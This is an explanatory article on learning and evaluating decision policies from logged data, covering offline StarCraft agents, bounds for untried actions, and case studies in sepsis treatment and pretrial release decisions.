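|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1380 |
| Cloning, then further training on top players' wins | 1485 |
| Best agent that learned from outcomes offline | 1578 |
| AlphaStar Final, which also trained by playing | 2968 |

By the usual Elo formula, the best offline agent should win about 76% of games against the plain clone and 63% against the improved one. Learning from outcomes therefore helps, but copying more selectively achieves a fair part of the gain. The same agent should win about one game in 3,000 against AlphaStar Final. AlphaStar Final used several orders of magnitude more computing power and separate networks for each of the game's three factions, so its extra experience doesn't explain the whole difference.

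These ratings compare programs with each other. Mathieu and colleagues did not test the agents against the people whose games they learned from, so the experiment doesn't show that an offline agent played better than those people.

A clone trained on all the players' games beat the built-in opponent 84% of the time. A clone trained only on games by players rated above 6000, about 2% of the data, won 65%, and one trained only on those players' wins won 51%. The best clone, which trained on everyone's games first and then on wins by players rated above 6200, won 89%. The weaker players' games helped because they taught the network how the game works, even if it shouldn't imitate their decisions in the end.

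Averaging also helped. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8, a much smaller reduction than in the chess experiment, raised the plain clone's win rate from 84% to 88% and one outcome-trained agent's from 93% to 98%.

### How much does repeated improvement add?

All the successful outcome-trained agents in the StarCraft test used only one round of improvement on the players' policy. The researchers estimated how often each position led to victory for the people who played it, then shifted the policy towards actions that did better than this estimate. In principle, a learner can repeat the process by estimating the value of the improved policy and improving on that. An early action may look poor only because the players rarely followed it up well, and a second round can correct this.

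In StarCraft, further rounds hurt performance. When the researchers updated the value estimate along with the policy, the win rate rose at first and then fell. Search, in which an agent looks several moves ahead before acting, made a clone stronger. But when they trained a new agent to imitate the moves chosen by search, adding search to that agent made it worse. They think search probably picked actions that were missing from the data and had inflated value estimates. Several standard methods that work on small benchmarks, including batch-constrained Q-learning, did no better than cloning, and an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning never beat the built-in opponent.

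Kumar, Hong and colleagues found the opposite on seven Atari games. With noisy expert data, CQL, which improves its policy repeatedly, did much better than a method that improves it only once. They also prove that further rounds of improvement help when the logging policy rarely takes the good actions, if the data still cover the best policy well enough. An Atari game has at most 18 actions per step, so a log can cover them far more easily than StarCraft's. This probably explains much of the disagreement, although the two studies also used different algorithms.

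The more recent *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) separates the number of improvements from their size, using nine datasets of simulated robots that walk, hop or run. It starts from a standard method that trains a policy to choose actions with high estimated values but penalizes it for moving away from the logged actions. It then adds further stages, each of which penalizes moving away from the previous stage's policy. These steps all use the same value estimate, whereas the StarCraft and Atari comparisons also concern making new estimates for each improved policy.

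With small steps of equal size, one stage scored 62.6 on average and two scored 67.9, on a scale where 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. When the researchers held the total step size fixed and divided it among more stages, the benefit depended on that size:

| Total step size | One stage | Four stages |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

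The one-stage method does best at a total size of 1.5, so the 38-point gap in the middle row mostly reflects a step that is too large for it. A fairer comparison uses each method's better range, which gives 66.6 for one stage and 79.9 for four. Even this somewhat favors the four-stage method, because the researchers set the range boundaries after seeing where it did well.

Within the four-stage runs in that middle range, the last policy scored about 9 points more than the first, which is a more direct measure of what refinement adds. For larger totals, from 12 to 20, the difference was almost zero. Choi and colleagues also tested a version that kept every later stage close to the first policy instead of the previous one. It did about as well on average, so the benefit may not come from changing the reference policy at each stage. With a different value estimate, extra stages helped on some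 datasets but made the policy collapse on two that contained only expert data.

A second improvement can add several points when the data are varied and the steps are modest. None of these experiments showed gains that continued indefinitely, and the StarCraft agents got worse at the second attempt.

### AlphaZero made its own data

The best-known programs that outplay humans were not limited to a fixed log. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. It was given only the rules, started from random play, and learned entirely from games against itself.

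Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games by amateurs and professionals, and then improved by playing. DeepMind (2017), the company that developed them, reports that AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated a human champion.

Self-play removes the limit set by the logs because the program can try a move that no one has recorded and see the result. Playing a move it overrates also corrects its estimate of that move, which a fixed log can't do. Because each new game is played with the current policy, the data continue to cover the positions that policy reaches as it changes.

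This takes a great many trials. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games of chess in roughly nine hours. A computer can play that many games because the rules of chess determine both the next position and the winner, so it can produce the outcome of any move by itself. No rules determine how a customer of the complaints desk will respond to a replacement, so someone has to send one to find out.

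## What can be concluded about actions outside the data, and on what assumptions?

Until someone sends a replacement, any conclusion about replacements depends on an assumption about them. Weak assumptions usually leave a wide range of possible values. Stronger ones narrow it, and the strongest give a single number, which may be wrong without any sign of it in the log. Statisticians call the process of deriving the range that the data and stated assumptions allow partial identification.

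### Assuming only that outcomes have limits

An answer either resolves a complaint or doesn't, so the success rate of replacements lies between 0 and 1. More generally, suppose every outcome lies between ℓ and u, and let m be the share of the target policy's decisions that the log doesn't support:

m = Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a∈U(x)} π(a|x).

The supported decisions contribute an amount S to the policy's value, which IPS estimates. The unsupported ones contribute something between ℓm and um, so

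S + ℓm ≤ V(π) ≤ S + um.

The width of this range is m(u − ℓ). For the policy of half refunds and half replacements, m is 0.5, so the width is 0.5 however large the log is. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy Evaluation Beyond Overlap*, credit these bounds to the economist Charles Manski's work published in 1990.

Such a range can settle some comparisons. Even if every replacement worked, sending replacements to 15% of customers and apologies to the rest would resolve only 57.5% of complaints, compared with 60% for always refunding. Sending replacements to 5% and refunds to the rest would resolve between 57% and 62%, so the desk could lose up to three percentage points or gain up to two. But the range can never show that replacements beat refunds, because its lower end assumes that every replacement fails.

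The limits hold by definition for yes-or-no outcomes, but for an outcome such as a customer's future spending, the analyst has to choose an upper limit. If the true average exceeds that limit, the policy's value may lie outside the range.

### Assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes

If an action appears in the log for some situations but not for others, nearby situations may be informative. Khan and colleagues assume that the average outcome of an action can't change too quickly from one situation to the next:

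|q(x,a) − q(x′,a)| ≤ L · d(x,x′),

where d is a measure of distance between situations and L is a limit that the analyst chooses. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. In an unsupported situation x, the outcome must then be at least

max over supported x′ of [q(x′,a) − L · d(x,x′)],

and at most the smallest value of q(x′,a) + L · d(x,x′).

Suppose the desk gives refunds only on orders up to $100, where they resolve 60% of complaints regardless of the amount. If the success rate changes by at most 2 percentage points for every $10, refunds on $150 orders would resolve between 50% and 70%. On $200 orders the range is 40% to 80%, and by $400 it is 0% to 100%. The assumption doesn't help with replacements, because the desk has never sent one.

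Khan and colleagues prove that with enough data these bounds are the narrowest the assumption allows. They are also easy to compute, because unsupported situations don't tighten each other's ranges. Going from $100 to $200 by way of $150 covers the same distance as going directly, so the $150 orders don't narrow the range any further.

The researchers tested the method on visits to Yahoo's front page from 2009, when the site chose its featured articles at random. They kept only the visits that a more selective policy could have produced. That policy showed users who scored 0.5 or less on one feature only the more promising half of the articles. The target policies lowered this cut-off, so they would show some users articles that the reduced log never paired with such users. With L = 1, the results were:

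| Cut-off in the target policy | Visits with missing actions | Narrowing compared with Manski's range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.30 | 10.8% | 79.1% |
| 0.35 | 7.0% | 83.7% |
| 0.40 | 4.3% | 91.5% |

Each feature runs from 0 to 1, so L = 1 allows the chance of a click to go from 0 to 1 as a single feature does. Even this weak limit narrows the ranges a lot, because these users are within 0.25 of the old cut-off. With larger values of L, the ranges always overlapped the confidence interval from the fully random data, though sometimes only slightly.

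An analyst can partly check the choice of L. If outcomes in the supported region already change faster than L allows, L is too small, though this may not show until the log is large. Khan and colleagues show this with a yeast dataset, counting how often the range contained the true value to within 0.01. When the fitted outcomes violated the limit, the method gave no range, which they counted as a miss. With L = 1, the success rate was 41% at 1,000 cases and zero at 3,000. With L = 2, it rose to 86% at 5,000 cases and then fell to 9.5% at 10,000. With L between 3 and 5, it was 97% to 98% at 10,000 cases.

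Passing the check doesn't show that outcomes are equally smooth where the action is missing. People often set a cutoff where they expect cases to differ. If customers with orders above $100 regard a refund as the least they are owed, its success rate may drop right where the data stop. If it does, the range will miss the true rate, and the data will give no sign of the error.

The method also needs far more data when situations have many features. With the eight features of the yeast data, halving the typical error in the worst case takes about 1,000 times as many cases, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

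### Changing a fixed rule only where the worst case is better

The same ranges can guide the choice of a policy. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, start from a log produced by a fixed rule. They score each policy using the logged outcomes where it agrees with that rule and the worst outcome their assumptions allow where it differs, then choose the policy with the highest total. The old rule can be scored from logged outcomes alone, so it is always available as a fallback. If the assumptions hold, the chosen policy is at least as good as the old rule, apart from sampling error.

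In one invented example, the old rule treats people with a score of 10 or more, although treatment would help everyone. Under a smoothness limit, the safe policy extends treatment down to a score of 4. This improves the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for treating everyone. Below 4, the range of possible outcomes with treatment includes values worse than the known outcome without it, so the safe policy keeps the old rule.

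Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to the Public Safety Assessment, which scores arrested people for judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. One part of the assessment adds points for factors such as a current violent offence and past convictions, and raises a violence flag at four points or more. A field experiment with 1,891 cases randomised whether the judge received the assessment but kept the scoring rule fixed, so no report flagged a person with fewer than four points or omitted the flag for a person with four or more.

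The researchers therefore had to extrapolate the effect of a report on violent offending from one side of the threshold to the other. They assumed that this effect could change per point by at most three times the largest difference between neighbouring estimates. For reports without a flag, this limit was 0.047 per point, small enough to be informative. For reports with a flag, it was 1.3 per point, which ruled out almost nothing because the effect can only lie between −1 and 1.

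The new rule depends on how bad the researchers consider a new violent offence compared with raising a flag. If they consider it between 1 and 11 times as bad, the safe rule raises a flag only at six points, which removes 95% of flags. At 11 times or more, the rule keeps the old threshold. The data were too noisy to justify changing the separate recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

The case for removing the flags depends on their assumed cost and on the assumption that removal can't increase violent offending by much. The experiment did not show that the flags were useless. The ranges use 80% confidence intervals, a fairly lenient standard. The limit of 0.047 comes from people with fewer than four points, and it can't be tested on people with four or more because the data contain no unflagged reports on them. If leaving out the flag has a larger effect on them, the new rule could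 be worse than the old one.

### Untried actions made of tried parts

An untried action may share features with actions in the log. In the simplest version, each action has a list of known features φ(a), and its average outcome is a weighted sum of them:

q(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + …

Let the desk's first feature be 1 for every answer and the second be the share of the price refunded. An apology is then (1, 0) and a full refund is (1, 1). A half refund is (1, 0.5), midway between the two, so the formula gives it a success rate of 55%, though nobody has ever sent one.

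The coverage coefficient is infinite for this policy, because the action never appears in the data. Jiang and Xie describe a measure that looks at features instead:

C = φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄,

where φ̄ is the average feature list under the target policy and Σ is the average of φφᵀ in the data. It is finite whenever the logged features can be combined to give φ̄. For "always refund", C is 10, the same as the weight in IPS. For half refunds it is only 2.8, because that estimate averages the results for apologies and refunds. For double refunds, (1, 2), it is 41. The formula puts their success rate at 70%, with a standard error of about 0.03.

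The standard error doesn't account for the chance that the formula is wrong. Customers might take a half refund as an insult and respond worse to it than to an apology. The analyst can't detect this from the log, because a straight line fits any two points. If the desk had also tried 25% refunds, the analyst could check whether all three results lie on a line.

The answer also depends on which features the analyst chooses. If "sends a new item" is a third feature, replacements are (1, 0, 1). No logged answer has the third feature, so the formula cannot determine the success rate of replacements. If the second feature is instead the value of what the customer receives, a replacement has the same features as a refund, and the formula estimates its success rate at 60%. The true rate is 90% in World A and 10% in World B.

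Features of the situation can fill gaps in the same way. Ben-Michael and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no facts and a rule that takes a different action only when both are true. At the desk, staff might refund orders that are both late and faulty, and apologise for the rest. Apologies might resolve 70% of complaints when the order is neither late nor faulty, 60% when it is only late and 40% when it is only faulty. If the effects of lateness and faultiness add up, apologies would resolve 60 + 40 − 70 = 30% when the order is both. The desk should then keep refunding these orders unless refunds resolve fewer than 30% of the complaints. But the desk can't check from its data whether the effects add up, because no customer whose order was both late and faulty received an apology.

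For sequences, the features describe states as well as actions, and Jiang and Xie still require completeness.

### Weighting by features instead of actions

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, use features without assuming a formula for the outcome. An embedding e is a description of an action, such as a film's genre. Their estimator weights each case by how often its embedding occurs under the two policies:

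w(x,e) = p(e|x,π) / p(e|x,π0).

Two conditions replace overlap. In each situation, the log must contain every embedding that the target policy can produce, and the action must affect the outcome only through its embedding. The first condition is easier to satisfy than ordinary overlap. In one example, 20% of the time the target policy takes an action that the log doesn't contain. Each action can produce any of three embeddings, and all three appear in the log. Every embedding therefore has a finite weight, and the largest is 1.5, compared with 4 for the largest finite action weight.

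Saito and Joachims acknowledge that the second condition is hard to verify from a log. If the desk classes refunds and replacements together as "compensation", the estimator gives 0.60 for the policy of half refunds and half replacements. That is 0.15 too low in World A and 0.25 too high in World B. When the condition fails, the bias is larger if actions with the same embedding have very different outcomes, or if the target policy favours some of them much more than the logging policy did.

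In simulations with 10,000 cases, the mean squared error of IPS was 1.4 times that of the embedding estimator with 10 actions and 12.4 times with 5,000. In another simulation, up to 900 of 1,000 actions had zero propensity. The embedding estimator remained accurate when it used the true weights, but became less accurate with many missing actions when it estimated them. The researchers had generated the outcomes so that the second condition held. On logs from an online fashion shop with 240 items, the estimator did about as well as IPS. A version that selected which features to use beat IPS in about 80% of runs.

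Dropping features can help because a coarser description of the actions makes the weights less variable, though it adds some bias. In a test with 20 features, the estimator did best without four of them, even though all 20 affected the outcome. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) takes the features from inside a model trained to predict outcomes, because practitioners often can't define good ones by hand. For an action with no logged outcomes, the model still needs other information, such as a product description.

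### Using earlier situations

A log may have no examples of an action in the current situation but still have examples of it after the same earlier situations. For example, the desk's staff might always refund customers who sound angry on their second call and apologise to the others. The log would then contain no apologies to angry second callers, but among customers whose first calls were alike, some would later have received refunds and others apologies.

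Tamano uses such earlier information in the estimator DOLCE. It has the form of the doubly robust estimator, but its weights compare how often the two policies take each action given the earlier situation. Overlap then has to hold only for earlier situations, and an analyst can check whether it does. Given the current situation, the logged action must also not depend on the earlier one.

Among cases with the same earlier situation and the same action, the outcome model's error must also not depend on the current situation. The estimator can then measure the error where the action occurred and correct for it where the action is missing. At the desk, the model's error on apologies would have to be the same for angry and calm second callers whose first calls were alike. Tamano trains the model to satisfy this condition and scores how well it does, but the score covers only logged combinations.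 Every logged apology went to a calm caller, so the score can't test whether the condition holds for apologies to angry callers.

In simulations that satisfied the conditions, DOLCE stayed almost unbiased as the share of cases with missing actions rose, while the errors of the standard methods grew sharply. A test on intensive care records evaluated a policy for giving drugs that raise blood pressure, with success defined as adequate pressure an hour later. All four methods estimated success rates of 95.3% or 95.4%, so the test couldn't show which was best.

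### Predicting the results of new actions

An analyst who trusts a complete model of outcomes can again get a single estimate, even for a new action. The prediction can also come from outside the log, for example from an expert or a language model's general knowledge. But the analyst can't use the log to test predictions for actions missing from it. In the Yahoo test, the fitted model overestimated the value of the target policies, and its error grew as they differed more from the logging policy.

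London and Joachims (2020), in *Offline Policy Evaluation with New Arms*, study music, films or advertisements that become available after the logging ends. They bound the model's average error under the target policy. Besides the error on logged cases and some sampling terms, the bound has two parts:

- The *discrepancy* compares how much two candidate models disagree on the target policy's cases and on the logged ones, and takes the largest difference over all pairs. An analyst can estimate it without any outcomes for the new actions.
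- The *approximation error* is the smallest combined error that any candidate model achieves on logged and target cases. It is zero if the candidates include the true model, but an analyst can't measure it without outcomes for the new actions.

At the desk, suppose the analyst allows two candidate models that are both right about apologies and refunds, but one predicts 90% for replacements and the other predicts 10%. For "always replace", the discrepancy is 0.8 and the approximation error is zero in both World A and World B. If the analyst instead allows only one model, which predicts 60%, the discrepancy falls to zero, but the approximation error rises to 0.3 in World A and 0.5 in World B. Narrowing the set of models has moved the uncertainty from the discrepancy, which the analyst can estimate, to the approximation error, which is unknown.

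London and Joachims suggest training the model with more weight on logged cases that resemble those of the target policy. This is circular when the model's predictions determine the policy, because the weights then depend on a policy that isn't known until the model is trained. They propose training first for a plausible intermediate policy, which may be close enough to the final one.

### Questions that the log can answer

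Instead of adding assumptions about missing actions, an analyst can ask about smaller changes. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2024), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, build on a method that Kennedy introduced in 2019. For a choice between two actions, the new policy multiplies the odds of one of them by a factor δ, which may vary between situations. If the action's propensity is π0(x), its new probability is

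δπ0(x) / [δπ0(x) + 1 − π0(x)].

With δ = 3, the desk would refund 25% of customers instead of 10% and resolve 52.5% of complaints instead of 51%. No weight in this evaluation exceeds 3. The formula leaves propensities of 0 and 1 unchanged, so evaluating the new policy never requires an outcome that the log can't contain. The analyst doesn't need another assumption in place of overlap, but still has to rule out hidden common causes.

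The method keeps every exclusion in the old policy, including mistaken ones, so the desk would never send a replacement. As δ grows, the policy gets closer to always refunding, but the weights for refunds approach the usual 1/π0(x).

Some fixed rules also create small natural experiments at their thresholds. The online marketplace Mercari offered coupons to new customers if a model's prediction of the coupon's effect was in the top 80%. Customers just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, but only those above it got the offer. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) calculates propensities by averaging the rule's choices over a small neighbourhood of each case. At a smooth border between two actions, each action has a propensity of about one half.

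This requires that any jump in average outcomes at the border be due to the action. That assumption would fail if Mercari used the same border to decide on another offer, which the company could check. To evaluate policies far from the border, Narita and colleagues also assume that the difference between two actions is the same for everyone. In simulations where this was true, their method had a typical error of about 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a regression that used the wrong formula for the outcome. If the difference varies from person to person, the estimate describes only the people at the border.

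Mercari's customers with coupon offers spent less on average than those without, by 17% of the overall mean. Near the threshold, the estimated effect of an offer was positive, between 35% and 92% of the mean depending on the size of the neighbourhood. The estimates from the smallest neighbourhoods were very imprecise. With the largest one, each extra dollar of coupon cost raised purchases by about $92, with a standard error of $28, and Mercari needed $10 to break even. This supports lowering the threshold slightly, even if the effect varies between customers. Mercari could then measure the effect at the new threshold before lowering it again.

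## What happened when logged decisions were used in medicine, courts and online platforms?

Researchers have used logged decisions to design treatments for sepsis, to ask which defendants judges should release before trial, and to choose what websites show their visitors. In all three fields, the logs lack some of the outcomes that matter. Only online platforms have regularly been able to try a new policy and see whether it performs as well as researchers estimated from the logs.

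### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to organ failure. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels, but they differ widely on doses and timing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used these differences to learn a treatment policy.

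The training data came from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and used 48 variables to sort patients into 750 states. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors gave 25 possible actions per step. Survival to 90 days counted as +100 and death as −100. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and calculated which action in each state gave the best expected outcome.

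The researchers built 500 versions of the policy, kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound, and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' decisions and 84.5 for the learned policy. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Imperial College London told the public in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time.

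The 84.5 is an off-policy estimate, since no doctor had treated anyone by following the policy, and it is suspiciously high. On a scale from −100 to +100, an average of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%, or less after allowing for discounting, while 16.4% of the patients in the test data died in hospital. For the estimate to be right, better doses of two familiar treatments would have had to prevent at least half of all deaths, in a disease where a decade of trials of new treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

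The estimate used importance weighting, with each weight divided by the average. Because the learned policy recommends only one action at a time, a stay would normally get a weight of zero if the doctor disagreed with the policy even once. To avoid this, the researchers evaluated a softened policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement still reduces a stay's weight about 2,400-fold, assuming that doctors choose both actions equally often. Most patients therefore hardly affect the result, even though all of them remain in the calculation.

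The doctors' propensities were also unknown, so the researchers had to estimate them from the same kind of records. They repeated this estimation with 500 different groupings of patients, and the lower bound for the learned policy exceeded the upper bound for the doctors in 66.4% of them.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Months before the AI Clinician appeared, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how little evidence such an evaluation can rest on. Komorowski and two of his AI Clinician co-authors also contributed to this paper. The team learned its own sepsis policy from the Boston records, again with 750 states, 25 actions and four-hour steps, and held back 3,855 patients for testing.

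On average, only 25 of those patients received the recommended action at every step. Since the others had a weight of zero, the effective sample size was at most 25. The matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for patients in general, because a shorter stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the recommendations. Even a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients.

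Unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted estimates were more realistic but couldn't reliably rank the policies. The learned policy looked better under one estimator that used an outcome model, but this advantage disappeared without the model. The policy with the highest model-free estimate was never to give any fluids or vasopressors.

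An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs and survive, while the other 20 are severely ill and receive drugs, and half of them die. A policy of never treating anyone matches only the 80 mild cases. Dividing by the average weight gives this policy an estimated survival rate of 100%, compared with 90% for the doctors. As with the complaints desk's replacements, the estimate in effect assumes that the missing cases would turn out like the logged ones, so that severely ill patients would do as well without treatment as mildly ill patients did.

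The learning algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the data contain many poor outcomes under aggressive treatment and almost no examples of minimal treatment. Gottesman and colleagues explain that the algorithm then ranks a treatment that was rarely or never tried above one with poor recorded outcomes.

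They also examined a popular shortcut for evaluating a policy, which is to plot mortality against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommends. For their learned policy, mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. But the plots had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small enough to look like zero on the plot. Patients did best when their doses matched the AI Clinician's recommendations, but this is therefore weak evidence that following the recommendations would have helped the other patients.

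The recommendations were also unstable. The team sorted patients into 100 states, then repeated the sorting from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original policy on only about 26% of treatment choices.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues point out that in the original AI Clinician paper's results, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They argue that the evaluation gives almost no weight to cases where the policy and the doctors chose differently, whether the patient lived or died. If the policy avoids treating very sick patients, their deaths count against the doctors but hardly against the policy.

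They then rebuilt the system with 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. The best policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to a mortality of about 30%, compared with the 40% of these patients who died. The policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the rebuilt system used a different model and a small, unrepresentative part of their data, and that one patient proves nothing about the original system. These objections seem fair. Komorowski and colleagues agree that weighting makes the no-drug policy look good by keeping only the healthiest patients, but they deny that this explains their own result, because their policy gives more vasopressor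 than the doctors did.

Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the logged decisions matched the recommended action. This counters the criticism that the policy relies on actions nobody took, although in the other 237 states the recommended action made up 5% or less of decisions. Matches are also much rarer over a sequence of decisions. If doctors take the recommended action 5% of the time, they take it twice in a row in only one case in 400, and an average stay in these data lasts about 14 steps. Komorowski and colleagues accept that little can be inferred where the recommended policy differs from the doctors' policy, and they describe the system as a proof of concept that is nowhere near ready to recommend doses to patients.

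The critics and the developers therefore disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which Komorowski also co-wrote, concludes that learning from such records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for discovering new treatments.

### When to start vasopressin

A later study addressed a much narrower question. Patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, a study known as OVISS, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for whether to start vasopressin or wait each hour. They learned it from the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on those of 10,217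 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

| In the external test data | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Patients whose care agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Importance weighting also favoured the rule.

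Overlap at a single step is much better than it was for the AI Clinician because there are two actions instead of 25. But the decisions recur every hour for up to five days, and the rule is far from normal practice. In 2,362 cases the doctors started vasopressin at some point and the rule also called for it, but the starting hours matched in only 338 (14%). Those 338 are about 4% of all the patients for whom the rule called for the drug. The odds ratio uses data from more patients than these because it compares care hour by hour, so a patient can count as following the rule in some hours and not in others. This makes it a less direct test of what would happen if doctors followed the rule throughout.

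The result also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave equal weight to each part of the reward. A hidden factor could explain the entire result if it were associated with both following the rule and survival by a ratio of about 1.46. More attentive care is an obvious candidate, which Kalimouttou and colleagues mention.

*ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, compares the result with earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. Together, those trials suggest a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The guide considers the benefit in OVISS larger than expected and advises caution. The critical care physician Natalie Achamallah, quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, also warns that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes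 these decisions better than clinicians do.

Starting vasopressin earlier in septic shock brought no benefit over starting it later in a trial of 3,959 patients at 13 US hospitals, reported in October 2026 (Quotidiano Sanità, *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero*, 2026). Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) attributes the finding to researchers at Intermountain Health in Salt Lake City. The trial appears to be VASSPR, a randomised trial in which whole hospitals switch between two strategies. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, one strategy adds vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and the other waits until 0.4.

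Those thresholds lie on either side of the median doses at which the OVISS rule and the doctors started the drug, so the trial is evidence against the idea that starting earlier is simply better. It doesn't refute the OVISS rule, because the rule picks a time for each patient. In the OVISS data, three simple rules, each based on one or two thresholds, did worse than the doctors' decisions. Only a trial that assigns some patients to the OVISS rule could settle whether individual timing helps.

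Such trials remain rare. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. The newest evidence on sepsis advice comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), which first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. The system's recommendations improved on the original decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then presented six complex decisions to 228 critical care physicians. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. A good average result on logged data can therefore hide poor advice in difficult cases, though doctors may catch some of it.

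### Selective labels in court

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often must decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court learns whether the defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation, in which past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome, in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

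The simplest remedy, assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, can fail because judges see things that the records leave out. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and a judge jails the 30 who behave erratically in the courtroom. If 10% of the other 70 miss their hearing, a model will predict 10% for all 100, even if 40% of the jailed defendants would have missed theirs. Exchangeability fails because the judge used unrecorded information. Adding that information to the data would restore exchangeability but reveal a lack of overlap, since this judge never releases anyone who behaves erratically.

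Lakkaraju and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, so that all judges see similar defendants. Judge A releases 90 out of 100, of whom 18 miss their hearing. Judge B releases 70 out of 100, of whom 10 miss theirs. To test an algorithm at B's release rate, we take the 90 people A released and count the 20 with the highest predicted risk as jailed. If 12 of those 20 missed their hearing, only six of the remaining 70 did, four fewer than under B. The calculation uses only recorded outcomes, because A released all 90 people.

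The method, called contraction, requires random assignment of cases to judges and enough cases from lenient judges. It can only evaluate decisions stricter than a lenient judge's, so it can't evaluate an algorithm that would release any of the ten people A jailed. If no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, comparing judges can't show how those defendants would behave if released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to 758,027 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to decide on release. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. Judges released about 74% of defendants. Among the 1% with the highest risk by the algorithm's predictions, they released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges' inconsistency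 had produced outcomes for many high-risk defendants, so overlap was better than one might expect.

The most lenient fifth of judges released about 83% of defendants. By choosing additional people to detain from among those released, the algorithm could match the lower failure rates of stricter judges with roughly half as many extra detentions as those judges made. This is the study's strongest evidence because it doesn't require guessing what the defendants jailed by the lenient judges would have done if released.

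The better-known figures come from a simulation covering all defendants, in which an algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Here the researchers did have to estimate jailed defendants' outcomes from those of similar released defendants. The second figure depends heavily on these estimates, because jailing far fewer people means releasing many whom the judges had kept in jail. The researchers also checked whether the gains would worsen other outcomes judges may care about, and found that violent crime and racial disparities could fall at the same time.

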